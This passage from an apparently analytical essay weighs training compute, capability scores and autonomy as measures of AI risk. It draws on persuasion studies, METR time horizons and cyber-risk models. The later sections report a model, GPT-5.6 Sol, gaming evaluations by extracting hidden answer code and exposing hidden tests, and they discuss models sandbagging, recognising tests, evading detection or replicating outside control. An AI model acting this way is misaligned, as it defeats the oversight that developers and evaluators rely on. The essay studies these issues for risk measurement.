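Applying the screening-off test to compute means comparing models that used the same amount of it but differ in date, algorithms or training method. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, gives an example. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

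Training compute is a poor measure of dose even when the model's release date is taken into account. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. This gap more likely reflects different training recipes at the two companies than a month of general progress, because a fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

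These comparisons use test scores as the response because hardly anyone has matched data on harm. But if models trained with equal compute can differ this much in skill, they probably also differ in risk in the many cases where risk depends on skill.

### How fast the recipes improve

Researchers call the improvement in training recipes algorithmic progress, and usually express it as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. The name is slightly misleading, because part of the improvement comes from better data.

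Ho and colleagues used the equation above to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. They took k from the Llama families and used it to calculate b for every other model with known compute. They then tracked how fast b rose among the leading models, excluding those that had learned from a larger model. It rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Using k from the Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, and using k from Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Allowing for statistical error as well, they give a range of 1 to 50.

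Other researchers have used different methods. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from what companies charge to run a model at a given level of performance, then adjusts for cheaper hardware and uses only open models to remove the effect of competition. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the models that reached each of several capability levels with the least training compute and fits a line through each series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on a study from 2024.

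| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3× | – |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | – | 2–6× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | about 60× | – |

MIRI's figure depends on how much weight each capability level gets. Epoch AI lists the median from the same work as 16× and the author's overall guess as 20×, with a range of 2 to 200.

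Almost everyone finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, but the rate is very uncertain because companies don't publish their compute and most tests become too easy for models within a year or two. Estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. Ho concedes that his earlier work assumed all companies had equally good training recipes at any given date. He reports that, according to a critic, Parker Whitfill, correcting this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Developers can also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

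### Three years of drift

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years

compute needed = starting compute / gᵗ.

A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take the following amounts three years from now:

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6× | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 1.0 × 10²³ |
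| 60× | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

If training efficiency triples every year, a model trained three years from now with 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations would match one trained today with 27 times as many. If it grows sixfold every year, the ratio is 216. A fixed number of operations therefore represents a growing dose, and lawmakers who write such a number into law have to account for that growth.

The bottom row is hard to believe. It implies that a training run a fifteenth the size of the one for Qwen1.5-0.5B, a tiny open model from Alibaba, could produce the abilities of a 10²⁶ model. A 60× rate may describe how quickly others catch up soon after a breakthrough, but it probably can't last three years.

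Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar increase about 1.3× a year. Together with threefold annual algorithmic progress, this cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 3.9 each year, or about 59 over three years. A $100 million training run would then cost $1.7 million. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if this trend continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

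Gundlach and colleagues give reason to doubt that the drift will be so regular. An earlier study estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the individual innovations on small models, the combined gain was less than tenfold. They attribute most of the rest to the move from LSTMs to transformers and, to a much lesser extent, to the Chinchilla rule, both of which improve efficiency more as compute grows. An efficiency factor measured on large runs would then overstate the savings on small ones, and future progress would depend partly on whether developers keep scaling up.

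The evidence for this is also thin. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated them to 10²³. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved over the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scaling would.

### Operations of unequal worth

Using total training compute as the dose counts every operation equally. This was a tolerable simplification while pre-training made up 90 to 99% of the total, but around September 2024 developers found ways to get much more out of post-training. They used reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers.

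Epoch AI, in a piece written jointly with staff at Google DeepMind, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and on hard mathematics problems from 50% to 95%. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Spending the same amount on further pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. (OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, and part of the gain comes from letting o1 compute for longer when it answers.)

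GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are the clearest case of a larger dose going with a weaker effect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more training compute than GPT-5. Yet GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, while GPT-5 scores 2.65. With the average Llama value of k, reaching GPT-5's score through compute alone would take about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute. The separate values for the three Llama families give about 16 times, about 22 times and more than 100 times.

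Epoch's explanation is that reasoning techniques cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. For example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could use the new methods to match an older model with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI was under competitive pressure and lacked the time, data and spare computing to apply the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one. Epoch expected the dip in training compute to be temporary. It also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute overall once experiments are included, so which model had the larger dose depends on whether experiments count.

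Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of total training compute. Epoch estimates that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training. The coding-software company Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it used more compute for post-training than had been used to pre-train the base model. For the later Composer 2.5, built on another developer's open model, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went to additional training. Applying the formula 6 × parameters × tokens to pre-training alone would miss most of the compute in both cases.

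The high returns from reinforcement learning may not last. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, calculates from OpenAI's published results that reinforcement learning compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in compute at run time. He thinks the early gains took little compute because developers started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are thin and that the methods have probably become more efficient since. Either way, the effect of one reinforcement learning operation is not a fixed multiple of the effect of one pre-training operation.

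Distillation causes a different problem. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", which takes far less compute than learning the same things from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. The usual count of training compute includes only the student's training, although much of what the student learned depends on the compute that went into the teacher.

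If the best existing teacher was trained with 10²⁵ operations, distillation can produce a model of similar ability with less compute, but it doesn't provide a way to surpass the teacher with another 10²⁵. Distillation therefore weakens compute as a measure more for smaller models than for those at the frontier. Synthetic training text raises a similar question about which compute to count. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget, an unusually high share.

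### Effective compute

The obvious repair is to multiply the raw count by a correction for the quality of the recipe:

effective compute = efficiency factor × training compute.

If a new recipe needs a third of the compute to reach the same capability as an old one, its factor is 3, and 10²⁵ operations with the new recipe count as 3 × 10²⁵. Models with equal adjusted compute should then be equally capable, regardless of when they were trained.

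AI companies built early safety policies on training compute. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from the same year, called for them after every twofold rise. Anthropic also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, which the compute figure would not reflect.

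How often such a trigger fires depends heavily on the efficiency factor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If recipes improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold and a fourfold trigger fires about every six months. If recipes improve tenfold, effective compute grows 50-fold and the trigger fires about every four months. A company that assumed the slower rate when the faster one was true would test too late.

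The factor is hard to obtain independently of capability because it is defined by capability. To learn that a new recipe is three times as efficient, someone has to train models with the old and new recipes and compare their performance. In Ho and colleagues' equation, b is the part of a model's measured capability that its compute doesn't explain. Pharmacologists likewise needed blood samples before they could multiply a swallowed dose of paracetamol by the fraction that reaches the blood. But that fraction stays within a known range, while the factor for AI changes with each new recipe.

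Developers can estimate the factor in advance by comparing recipes on small training runs. This works if the factor is the same at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues dispute that. On their evidence, the factor also depends on the recipe chosen as the baseline. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM keeps growing as developers add compute, even if nobody invents anything new, while its advantage over another transformer doesn't grow. Effective compute can be useful for planning, but it is an estimate of capability in units of compute, and someone still has to check it against tests.

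### An experiment on persuasion

Most evidence about compute concerns exams and coding problems. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared compute with other influences on an outcome closer to harm, a chatbot's ability to change people's political opinions. They ran three studies with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, discussed the issue with a language model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statements again. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Control groups had no persuasive conversation.

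The studies covered 19 models and 707 issues. Training compute ranged from 7.2 × 10²¹ operations for Qwen1.5-0.5B to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3. (The paper calls this "effective compute", but for the open models it is the raw count of 6 × parameters × tokens, with no correction for algorithms. One entry, for Qwen1.5-110B, doesn't match the formula.)

Across all the models, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with a gain of 1.59 percentage points in persuasion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The clearest evidence comes from open models that the researchers post-trained identically, so that differences in method couldn't confound the result. Among these models, the gain was 1.83 points. Compute therefore predicts persuasiveness, and the relation is quite regular when post-training is held fixed.

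Among models post-trained by their own developers, the estimated gain was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. Compute barely predicted how persuasive one of these commercial products would be. However, there were few such models and outsiders had estimated their compute, which would make a real relation harder to detect.

Other influences were large by comparison:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
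|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older GPT-4o | 3.50 |
| Persuasion training with a reward model, open models | 2.32 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.29 |
| Personalising the arguments | 0.43 |

Comparing the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o is the closest thing to a screening-off test, because their estimated compute was about the same but OpenAI post-trained them differently. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the newer version would have needed about 160 times as much to account for the 3.50-point difference. OpenAI may have used somewhat more compute to post-train the newer version, but nowhere near that much. The newer version also beat GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are both thought to be considerably larger.

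The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot produced at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as the older GPT-4o, which had used roughly 50 times the compute. Training the open models to copy successful conversations had no clear effect. On models that commercial developers had already post-trained, the reward model added only 0.63 points on average.

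Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems. However, a much larger model selected the responses their small Llama model gave. As with distillation, the compute attributed to the small model therefore omits much of the compute behind its performance.

In the same study, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among models with commercial post-training. Claims per conversation resemble what toxicologists call an internal dose, a measure closer to the point of effect, and bigger models, reward models and prompts are partly ways of increasing it. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive,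 because a prompt that produces more claims may also change the conversation in other ways.

Changing someone's mind is not in itself a harm, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's, and telling the newer version to use facts and evidence reduced its share from 78% to 62%. In the first study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained a month later. Participants were paid, so the results don't show how many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot.

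### What compute has in its favour

Compute is a poor measure of dose on its own, but it is unusually easy to obtain. A developer has to reserve chips and money before a large training run starts, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use months before there is a model to test. Tests can reveal that a model is dangerous only after someone has built it.

Compute can also be compared across companies, and it is hard to hide at the largest scales. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that training requires physical infrastructure and a lot of power, and that governments can restrict access to advanced chips. Even BLOOM, a 2022 language model small by current standards, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when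 the customer isn't trying to disguise the training.

Epoch AI and its co-authors defend a limited role for compute because they expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. Compute can therefore be used to identify which models deserve closer examination, even though it doesn't predict exactly what each can do. The persuasion results are compatible with this view, since compute was a poor guide to a model's rank among commercial products but a useful one across a range of more than four orders of magnitude. The approach would fail for a harm that small models can cause after the right post-training.

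Developers can't easily conceal a large training run, but they could misstate the number of operations it used without much difficulty. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical means of checking them. Power readings can show that a large computing job is under way, but on their own they aren't enough to distinguish training a language model from running a climate simulation. Some Nvidia chips already contain counters that track operations, but engineers designed them to help find faults, not to resist tampering.

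## Measured capability as the dose

If training compute resembles an administered dose, measured capability resembles an internal one. When a developer gets a better model from the same compute, the capability score rises without a separate adjustment for efficiency. But a chemist testing blood for paracetamol measures the drug's concentration directly and can check one instrument against another. Capability has no unit of its own, so investigators infer it from performance on a set of tasks, and the result depends on which tasks they choose and how they score them.

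### General and hazard-specific measures

Some measures try to capture ability across the board. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this with the approach of Ho and colleagues. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, instead reports a "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt a set of software tasks while METR records how long they take. METR then runs an AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools and left to work through many steps, six times on each task. Finally it fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time t:

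P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)ᵇ).

T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and b reflects how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works for two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

The time horizon is measured mainly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so it is less general than it looks. METR has found that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but differ in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A general score may therefore be a poor guide to a particular hazard, just as the coumarin level in the blood was a poor guide to the level in the liver.

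Hazard-specific measures are meant to be the equivalent of the liver reading. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three kinds for cyber and biological misuse. Automated tests are repeatable and broad, but they reproduce the back-and-forth of a real attempt poorly. In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker. Human uplift trials compare how well people do in two groups, one with access to a model and one without. These trials come closest to the harm, though their results depend on who takes part, for how long and on which tasks.

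Tests of breaking into computers are the natural choice for ransomware. A biological attack involves laboratory work that software tasks barely measure, so an uplift trial seems more suitable. General measures fit harms that would come from a system doing skilled work alone for long stretches. METR used a time horizon this way when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and cited this when it judged the model a low-risk step with regard to automating AI research or "rogue replication", in which a system copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control.

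These pairings rest on reasoning about mechanism. Testing them would require models that score the same on a general index but differ in, say, cyber skill, along with a record of the harm each had caused. That record hardly exists. Murray, Barrett and colleagues report a shortage of data on harms directly linked to AI systems in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

### How reliable does success have to be?

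METR's first estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes. METR corrected a statistical mistake the following month, so its current values differ. For the same model and tasks, the dose is about fourteen times larger when measured by the 50% horizon than by the 80% horizon. Taken literally, the fitted curve implies a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result, so the nine-second figure only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises.

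METR finds that time horizons at 50% and 80% success rates have grown along very similar trends, so either can be used to track progress. Which one to use for judging danger depends on the harm.

Suppose a model gets into a company's network in 5% of attempts. Its average score looks poor. But if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

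1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which comes to 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50. An attacker who loses little by failing can keep trying, so the relevant statistic is success in many attempts, or a horizon at a low success rate. Like a peak concentration, it depends on the best moment and ignores the rest.

The opposite holds when a single failure ruins the whole attempt. Suppose an intruder must take 50 steps without setting off an alarm. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing all 50 is p⁵⁰, which is about 8% when p is 95% and about 61% when p is 99%. An investigator worried about this kind of attack should look at the 80% horizon or something stricter. The same applies to accidents in legitimate use. For example, an average score of 95% would be alarming in software that calculates drug doses.

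Real attempts are not independent, though. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third, and is inconsistent on the rest, for an average of around 50%. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. With this pattern, however, retrying helps only on the inconsistent third, so the agent would eventually solve about two-thirds of the tasks. (With only six runs per task, METR can't rule out that a hundred attempts would solve some of the others.) The formula for retries can therefore badly overstate the benefit of retrying, and the average success rate alone doesn't show by how much.

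### From a benchmark score to expected damage

The nearest thing to an explicit dose-response function for AI misuse comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists its work among the small number of publications on how to model such risks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out the general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. In simplified form, each model is

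R(B) = N(B) × f(B) × p(B) × h(B).

The exposure variable B is an AI system's result on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The response R is expected damage per year. N is the number of attackers, f is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the damage in dollars when it does.

The modellers start with a scenario, which combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. Their categories allow about 560 combinations. They kept nine, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In one, gangs of about ten experienced criminals break into small companies, copy and encrypt their files, and demand a ransom.

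Next they estimate the damage in a world where attackers get no useful help from AI. For the ransomware gangs, police reports, industry surveys and expert review led to ten gangs making 200 attempts a year each, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is itself a product of probabilities, because a gang has to get in, run its software, gain administrator rights, spread through the network and so on, and a failure at any step ends the attack. Harm is therefore sensitive to small gains in skill. If an attack had ten steps and AI raised the success rate of each from 70% to 80%, the whole attack would succeed nearly four times as often.

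For the indicator, the modellers chose two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the modellers rank by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that researchers had reported for rewards. The modellers tie each factor to one of the two benchmarks. For example, they tie the chance of getting into a network to BountyBench.

Experts supply the link between score and factor. In effect, they estimate how likely a gang with full access to a model is to succeed at a given step if a particular task is the hardest the model can solve. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. They then discuss their answers with one another and estimate again. The ransomware scenario required 50 such judgements, for ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The researchers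 approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

Because a panel takes weeks or months, the researchers used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts. One human specialist then looked over the results for implausible values.

The last step is a simulation. The program picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. The output is a distribution of yearly damage for each benchmark result. The researchers also ran the ransomware scenario with simulated experts, who produced these figures:

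| Ransomware against small companies | No useful AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Yearly damage, most likely value | – | $103 million | $196 million |
| Yearly damage, 5th to 95th percentile | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

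"AI of late 2025" means a system that solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The table omits the $102 million baseline because that figure is a simple product of best guesses, whereas the simulated distributions are so skewed that their most likely value is far below their average. Listing $102 million beside $103 million would wrongly suggest that AI made no difference.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and it rose the most for amateur phishing. The estimates were higher still for a system that solved the hardest benchmark tasks. No single factor drove the increases, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor.

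For espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, however, expected damage was lower when attackers used AI. The simulated experts reasoned that current tools would hinder such skilled groups. Murray and colleagues think part of the drop is an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which cut off extreme losses and lowered the average.

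### How much rests on expert judgement

Human and simulated experts answered the same questions only in the ransomware scenario, and there the humans expected much larger increases in damage, sometimes more than ten times as large. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. If the same gap holds elsewhere, the other eight scenarios understate the effect of AI considerably, unless the humans were wrong.

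The effect of the dose on damage is small compared with the uncertainty about the damage. In the table, moving from late-2025 AI to a system that solves the hardest tasks roughly doubles the most likely damage. At either level, the 95th percentile of damage is about 100 to 200 times the 5th.

Some links between benchmark and harm are also weak. Phishing showed the largest increase of any scenario with late-2025 AI, yet neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, a gap Murray and colleagues acknowledge. They tied ransom negotiation to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles might reflect how well a gang encrypts files. Here the experts are probably estimating the effect of AI from general knowledge and using the benchmark score as little more than a sign that AI has improved. The method encourages this to some extent, since it has experts infer a model's broader abilities from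 the hardest task it can solve.

The choice of statistic is a problem here too. The general method defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. But the cyber models use the hardest task an agent completes in a single attempt, which will often be a task the agent can complete only half the time. The experts may therefore have imagined a more reliable system than the one whose score goes into the model.

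Some evidence suggests that the process isn't arbitrary. In one check, the researchers secretly falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a reviewer, who objected to all three. But this was only one reviewer, and the probabilities described the world without AI, where statistics exist. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a way to test simulated experts against known answers by having them estimate how often AI agents succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks. This can show whether they judge task difficulty well, but not whether they convert a score into damage correctly, because no one has observed the right answer.

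Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they argue that publishing numbers still helps because critics can point to the particular estimate they reject. That seems right, and the models have already been useful in this way by showing how far human and simulated experts disagree about quantities. But the conversion from score to damage will need regular revision even if today's estimates are good. The models leave out most of what defenders might do in response, and as defenders adopt AI themselves, the same benchmark score should correspond to less harm.

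Risk is even harder to quantify for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to apply the same method to both. They produced what they describe as illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support any number.

### When the test gives the wrong reading

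A benchmark stops being informative once models solve nearly all of its tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench in 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% about a year and a half later. If the Cybench score is the dose, two models that both solve 100% would count as the same dose even if one were much more skilled.

The time horizon has run into this limit. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A related test measures what models can do without writing out intermediate reasoning, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores near the top of that test. The resulting estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour. Adding harder tasks solves the problem temporarily but changes the test. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4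 fell by 35% and 57%, even though the models had not changed.

Cheating can move the reading much further. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

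| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. It relied on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

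The right treatment depends partly on the harm. A stolen answer is a failure for an employer who wants working software. But if the concern is cyberattacks, breaking into the scoring system is close to the ability in question, and counting it as a failure leaves out part of the dose. Even then, 270 hours isn't necessarily a good estimate of hacking skill, because finding a bug in a test environment may be much easier than the task it replaced.

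A model that can recognise a test causes a different kind of error. It might underperform on tests of dangerous skills, or behave better than it would in ordinary use, whereas a chemical's concentration doesn't change because someone is about to draw blood. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Testers therefore can't treat the error as random noise that more runs would average out. This awareness doesn't prove that the model's scores were too low, and the cheating evidently raised them.

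### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies have built their safety frameworks around capability levels. They usually promise to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of skill. Anterola and colleagues cite a METR survey of twelve published policies, nine of which contain such thresholds.

OpenAI defines two levels of cybersecurity capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution in the model's February 2026 system card. In *Path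 to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind sets its threshold on the response rather than the dose. A model crosses it by giving enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore be High at OpenAI without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold, for example if it had the necessary skill but very few attackers could get access to it.

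A capability threshold turns a graded dose into a yes or no, and a model just below it can still pose considerable risk. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, the second of which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but accepted that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber capabilities. It once listed cyberattacks as a possible category, said that the right level wasn't yet clear, and dropped the category in February 2026, though it still runs the cyber tests.

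Murray and colleagues object that these frameworks never measure risk, so nobody can work out how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether the safeguard is enough. The US aviation regulator, by contrast, requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A company could reasonably answer that it can apply a capability threshold today, whereas a limit on expected harm depends on a conversion that experts disagree about by a factor of ten. Toxicologists face a similar trade-off when they set limits for workplace air. But they usually base those limits on an animal study, while Anterola and colleagues find that the companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification.

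### Capability and propensity

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. A person with the skill to poison a reservoir is not dangerous unless they are inclined to, and critics of capability measures make the same point about AI. For harm that a system causes on its own initiative,

P(harmful act) = P(able) × P(acts | able).

A skill test measures only the first factor. Two systems with the same time horizon could differ greatly in the second, and capability would then fail the screening-off test for this kind of harm.

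In misuse, however, a human attacker supplies the intention, so the system's own tendencies matter mainly through whether it refuses to help. Murray and colleagues assume that determined attackers can get around refusals or use a model with its safeguards removed. If that assumption is right, capability is a reasonable dose for cyberattacks and biological weapons. If safeguards became robust, the number of attackers who could use the capability would also matter.

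METR gives a different reason for focusing on capability when the risk is loss of control. It concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities because it thinks they are the more important limiting factor for catastrophe with current models. If P(able), the chance that a system is able to escape human control, is one in a thousand, the risk can't exceed one in a thousand, however strong the system's propensity to escape. This argument weakens as systems improve, because once P(able) approaches 1, further gains in capability add almost nothing to the risk and propensity determines it. METR likewise expects alignment, or how well a system's aims match what its developers intend, to become increasingly important.

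Testers can measure propensity to some extent by counting how often a system misbehaves when it has the opportunity. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) observes that safety benchmarks typically provide no direct way to translate their results into real-world harm. It proposes multiplying a model's failure rate on the benchmark by how common such situations are in use and by how severe the harm would be. A 1% failure rate could then be trivial or serious depending on frequency and severity, which the benchmark doesn't include.

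The two properties are also hard to measure separately. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was uncertain because of the model's propensity to cheat, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can change how often cheating occurs. METR was somewhat reassured by how visible the misbehaviour was, because this suggested OpenAI would also have detected more dangerous tendencies. It would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says that distinguishing this from real improvement requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside testers don't have in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

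## Autonomy, tools and permissions as the dose

An AI system with the ability and the tendency to make fraudulent payments can't make one without access to an account. That access depends on where someone has installed the system and what they have connected to it. Some researchers therefore want any measure of AI exposure to cover the setting as well as the model.

### Access and approval

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues) defines a system's available affordances as the resources and opportunities its environment gives it to influence the world. Examples include internet access and a program that runs code. Guardrails, such as a rule that the system must ask before spending money, reduce affordances.

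Autonomy is a separate matter. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The two can vary independently:

| | A person approves each step | Nobody approves individual steps |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access | A calculator that someone runs by hand | A calculator that runs all day in the background |
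| Wide access | An assistant with a company's email and files that asks before every action | The same assistant working overnight alone |

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, makes the same distinction between tools, which determine what actions an agent can take, and configuration, which determines how often it must ask permission. For example, users can set Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to ask permission for each action or to act without asking, with the same tools in both cases.

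Terminology varies between papers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) classifies running code as a capability and uses "affordances" for a system's components and design. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats permissions as a further limit within an affordance, as when an agent has access to a database but is allowed only to read it.

### Route and absorption

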